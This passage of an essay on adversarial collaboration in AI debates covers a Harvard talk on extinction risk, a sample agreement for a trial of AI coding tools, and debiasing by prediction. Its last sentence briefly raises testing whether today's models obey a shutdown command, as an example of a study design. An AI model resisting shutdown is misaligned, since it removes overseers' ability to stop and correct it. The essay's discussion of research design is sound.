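Participants in the 2023 collaboration hardly changed their views over weeks of work, but an audience at Harvard shifted in about an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk there on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

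Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

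The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The event shows that a talk can change such an audience's beliefs, but not that their new estimates were more accurate. They also became more confident, though nobody had tested their forecasts.

### A one-page agreement

Suppose a booster and a capability skeptic want to run a new trial of AI coding tools. They might sign something like this:

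1. We want to know how much AI agents change the time that experienced developers spend on projects they know well.
2. The arbiter will recruit 120 developers and choose 20 waiting tasks for each. A computer will decide at random which tasks allow AI. The trial will run from February to April 2027.
3. We will count all the hours a developer spends on a task until the project accepts the work. Developers will do one task at a time but may use several agents on it.
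4. The booster predicts that AI will save 40% of the time. The skeptic predicts 5%.
5. If developers refuse more than 5% of the tasks, we will both call the trial inconclusive.
6. Neither of us will later object to a part of the design that we approved here, unless the arbiter finds that someone did not follow it.
7. We will always give the result with its date, its uncertainty and the kind of developer it covers. After December 2027 we will call it out of date.

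| 95% confidence interval for the time saved | The booster will say | The skeptic will say |
|---|---|---|
| All above 25% | "The saving was large, as I expected." | "I was wrong. AI saves these developers a lot of time." |
| All between 10% and 25% | "I expected too much." | "I expected too little." |
| All below 10%, or a slowdown | "I was wrong. AI doesn't yet save these developers much time." | "The saving was small or absent, as I expected." |
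| Crosses 10% or 25% | "This doesn't settle our disagreement." | "This doesn't settle our disagreement." |

The fifth clause deals with the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, in which many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The other clauses let both people keep their wider views. The skeptic could concede that AI saves these developers half their time and still doubt that it will transform the economy.

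The trial needs a large number of tasks. METR's first trial used 246 and produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, which could easily have covered both thresholds. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so 2,400 tasks would reduce it to about 12 points. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers alone would cost $720,000.

### Without an opponent

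Most readers will never run a trial, but they can use part of the method alone. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. Asking students to be objective and unbiased made little difference. The researchers asked other students to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This "consider the opposite" instruction, a version of the reversal test, largely removed the bias in their ratings. The students may have wanted to be fair but not known how, in which case some reasoning that looks motivated is a failure to think of the alternative.

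Readers can also write down predictions and check them later. In December 2024, a forecaster at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, registered predictions for the end of 2025. The predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The forecaster noted that, according to conventional wisdom, people make the opposite mistakes.

### What it costs

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who took part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary projects, and agreeing on methods took a long time. But serious quarrels were rare, most thought the research was better than their other work, and 27 said they would do it again, some only under the right conditions. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody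 who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

Delay is a particular problem in research on AI. If opponents take six months to agree on a trial and another year to run and publish it, they may have accurate results about tools that nobody uses any more. Mellers and colleagues recommend agreeing on deadlines in advance, partly because delays lead to quarrels.

Willing opponents are also hard to find. People who suspect their theory is weak have the most reason to refuse, and a commentator with a large audience may lose more by conceding than by declining to take part. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone who shares the view but is less closely identified with it.

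Those who do take part seldom concede much. About a third of the scholars said views had shifted, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest called it complicated. None said the results had favoured the other side more, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues think motivated reasoning may persist even in these conditions, though many of the results were mixed. Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." Even so, readers can use a written prediction to see who should have changed their mind.

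Compromising to satisfy both sides can also make a test less relevant. Researchers who compared theories of consciousness this way warn in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to questions peripheral to the theories. The same could happen with AI risk. Alarmed researchers and danger skeptics might easily agree on a test of whether today's models obey a shutdown command, but their main dispute is about systems that don't exist yet.
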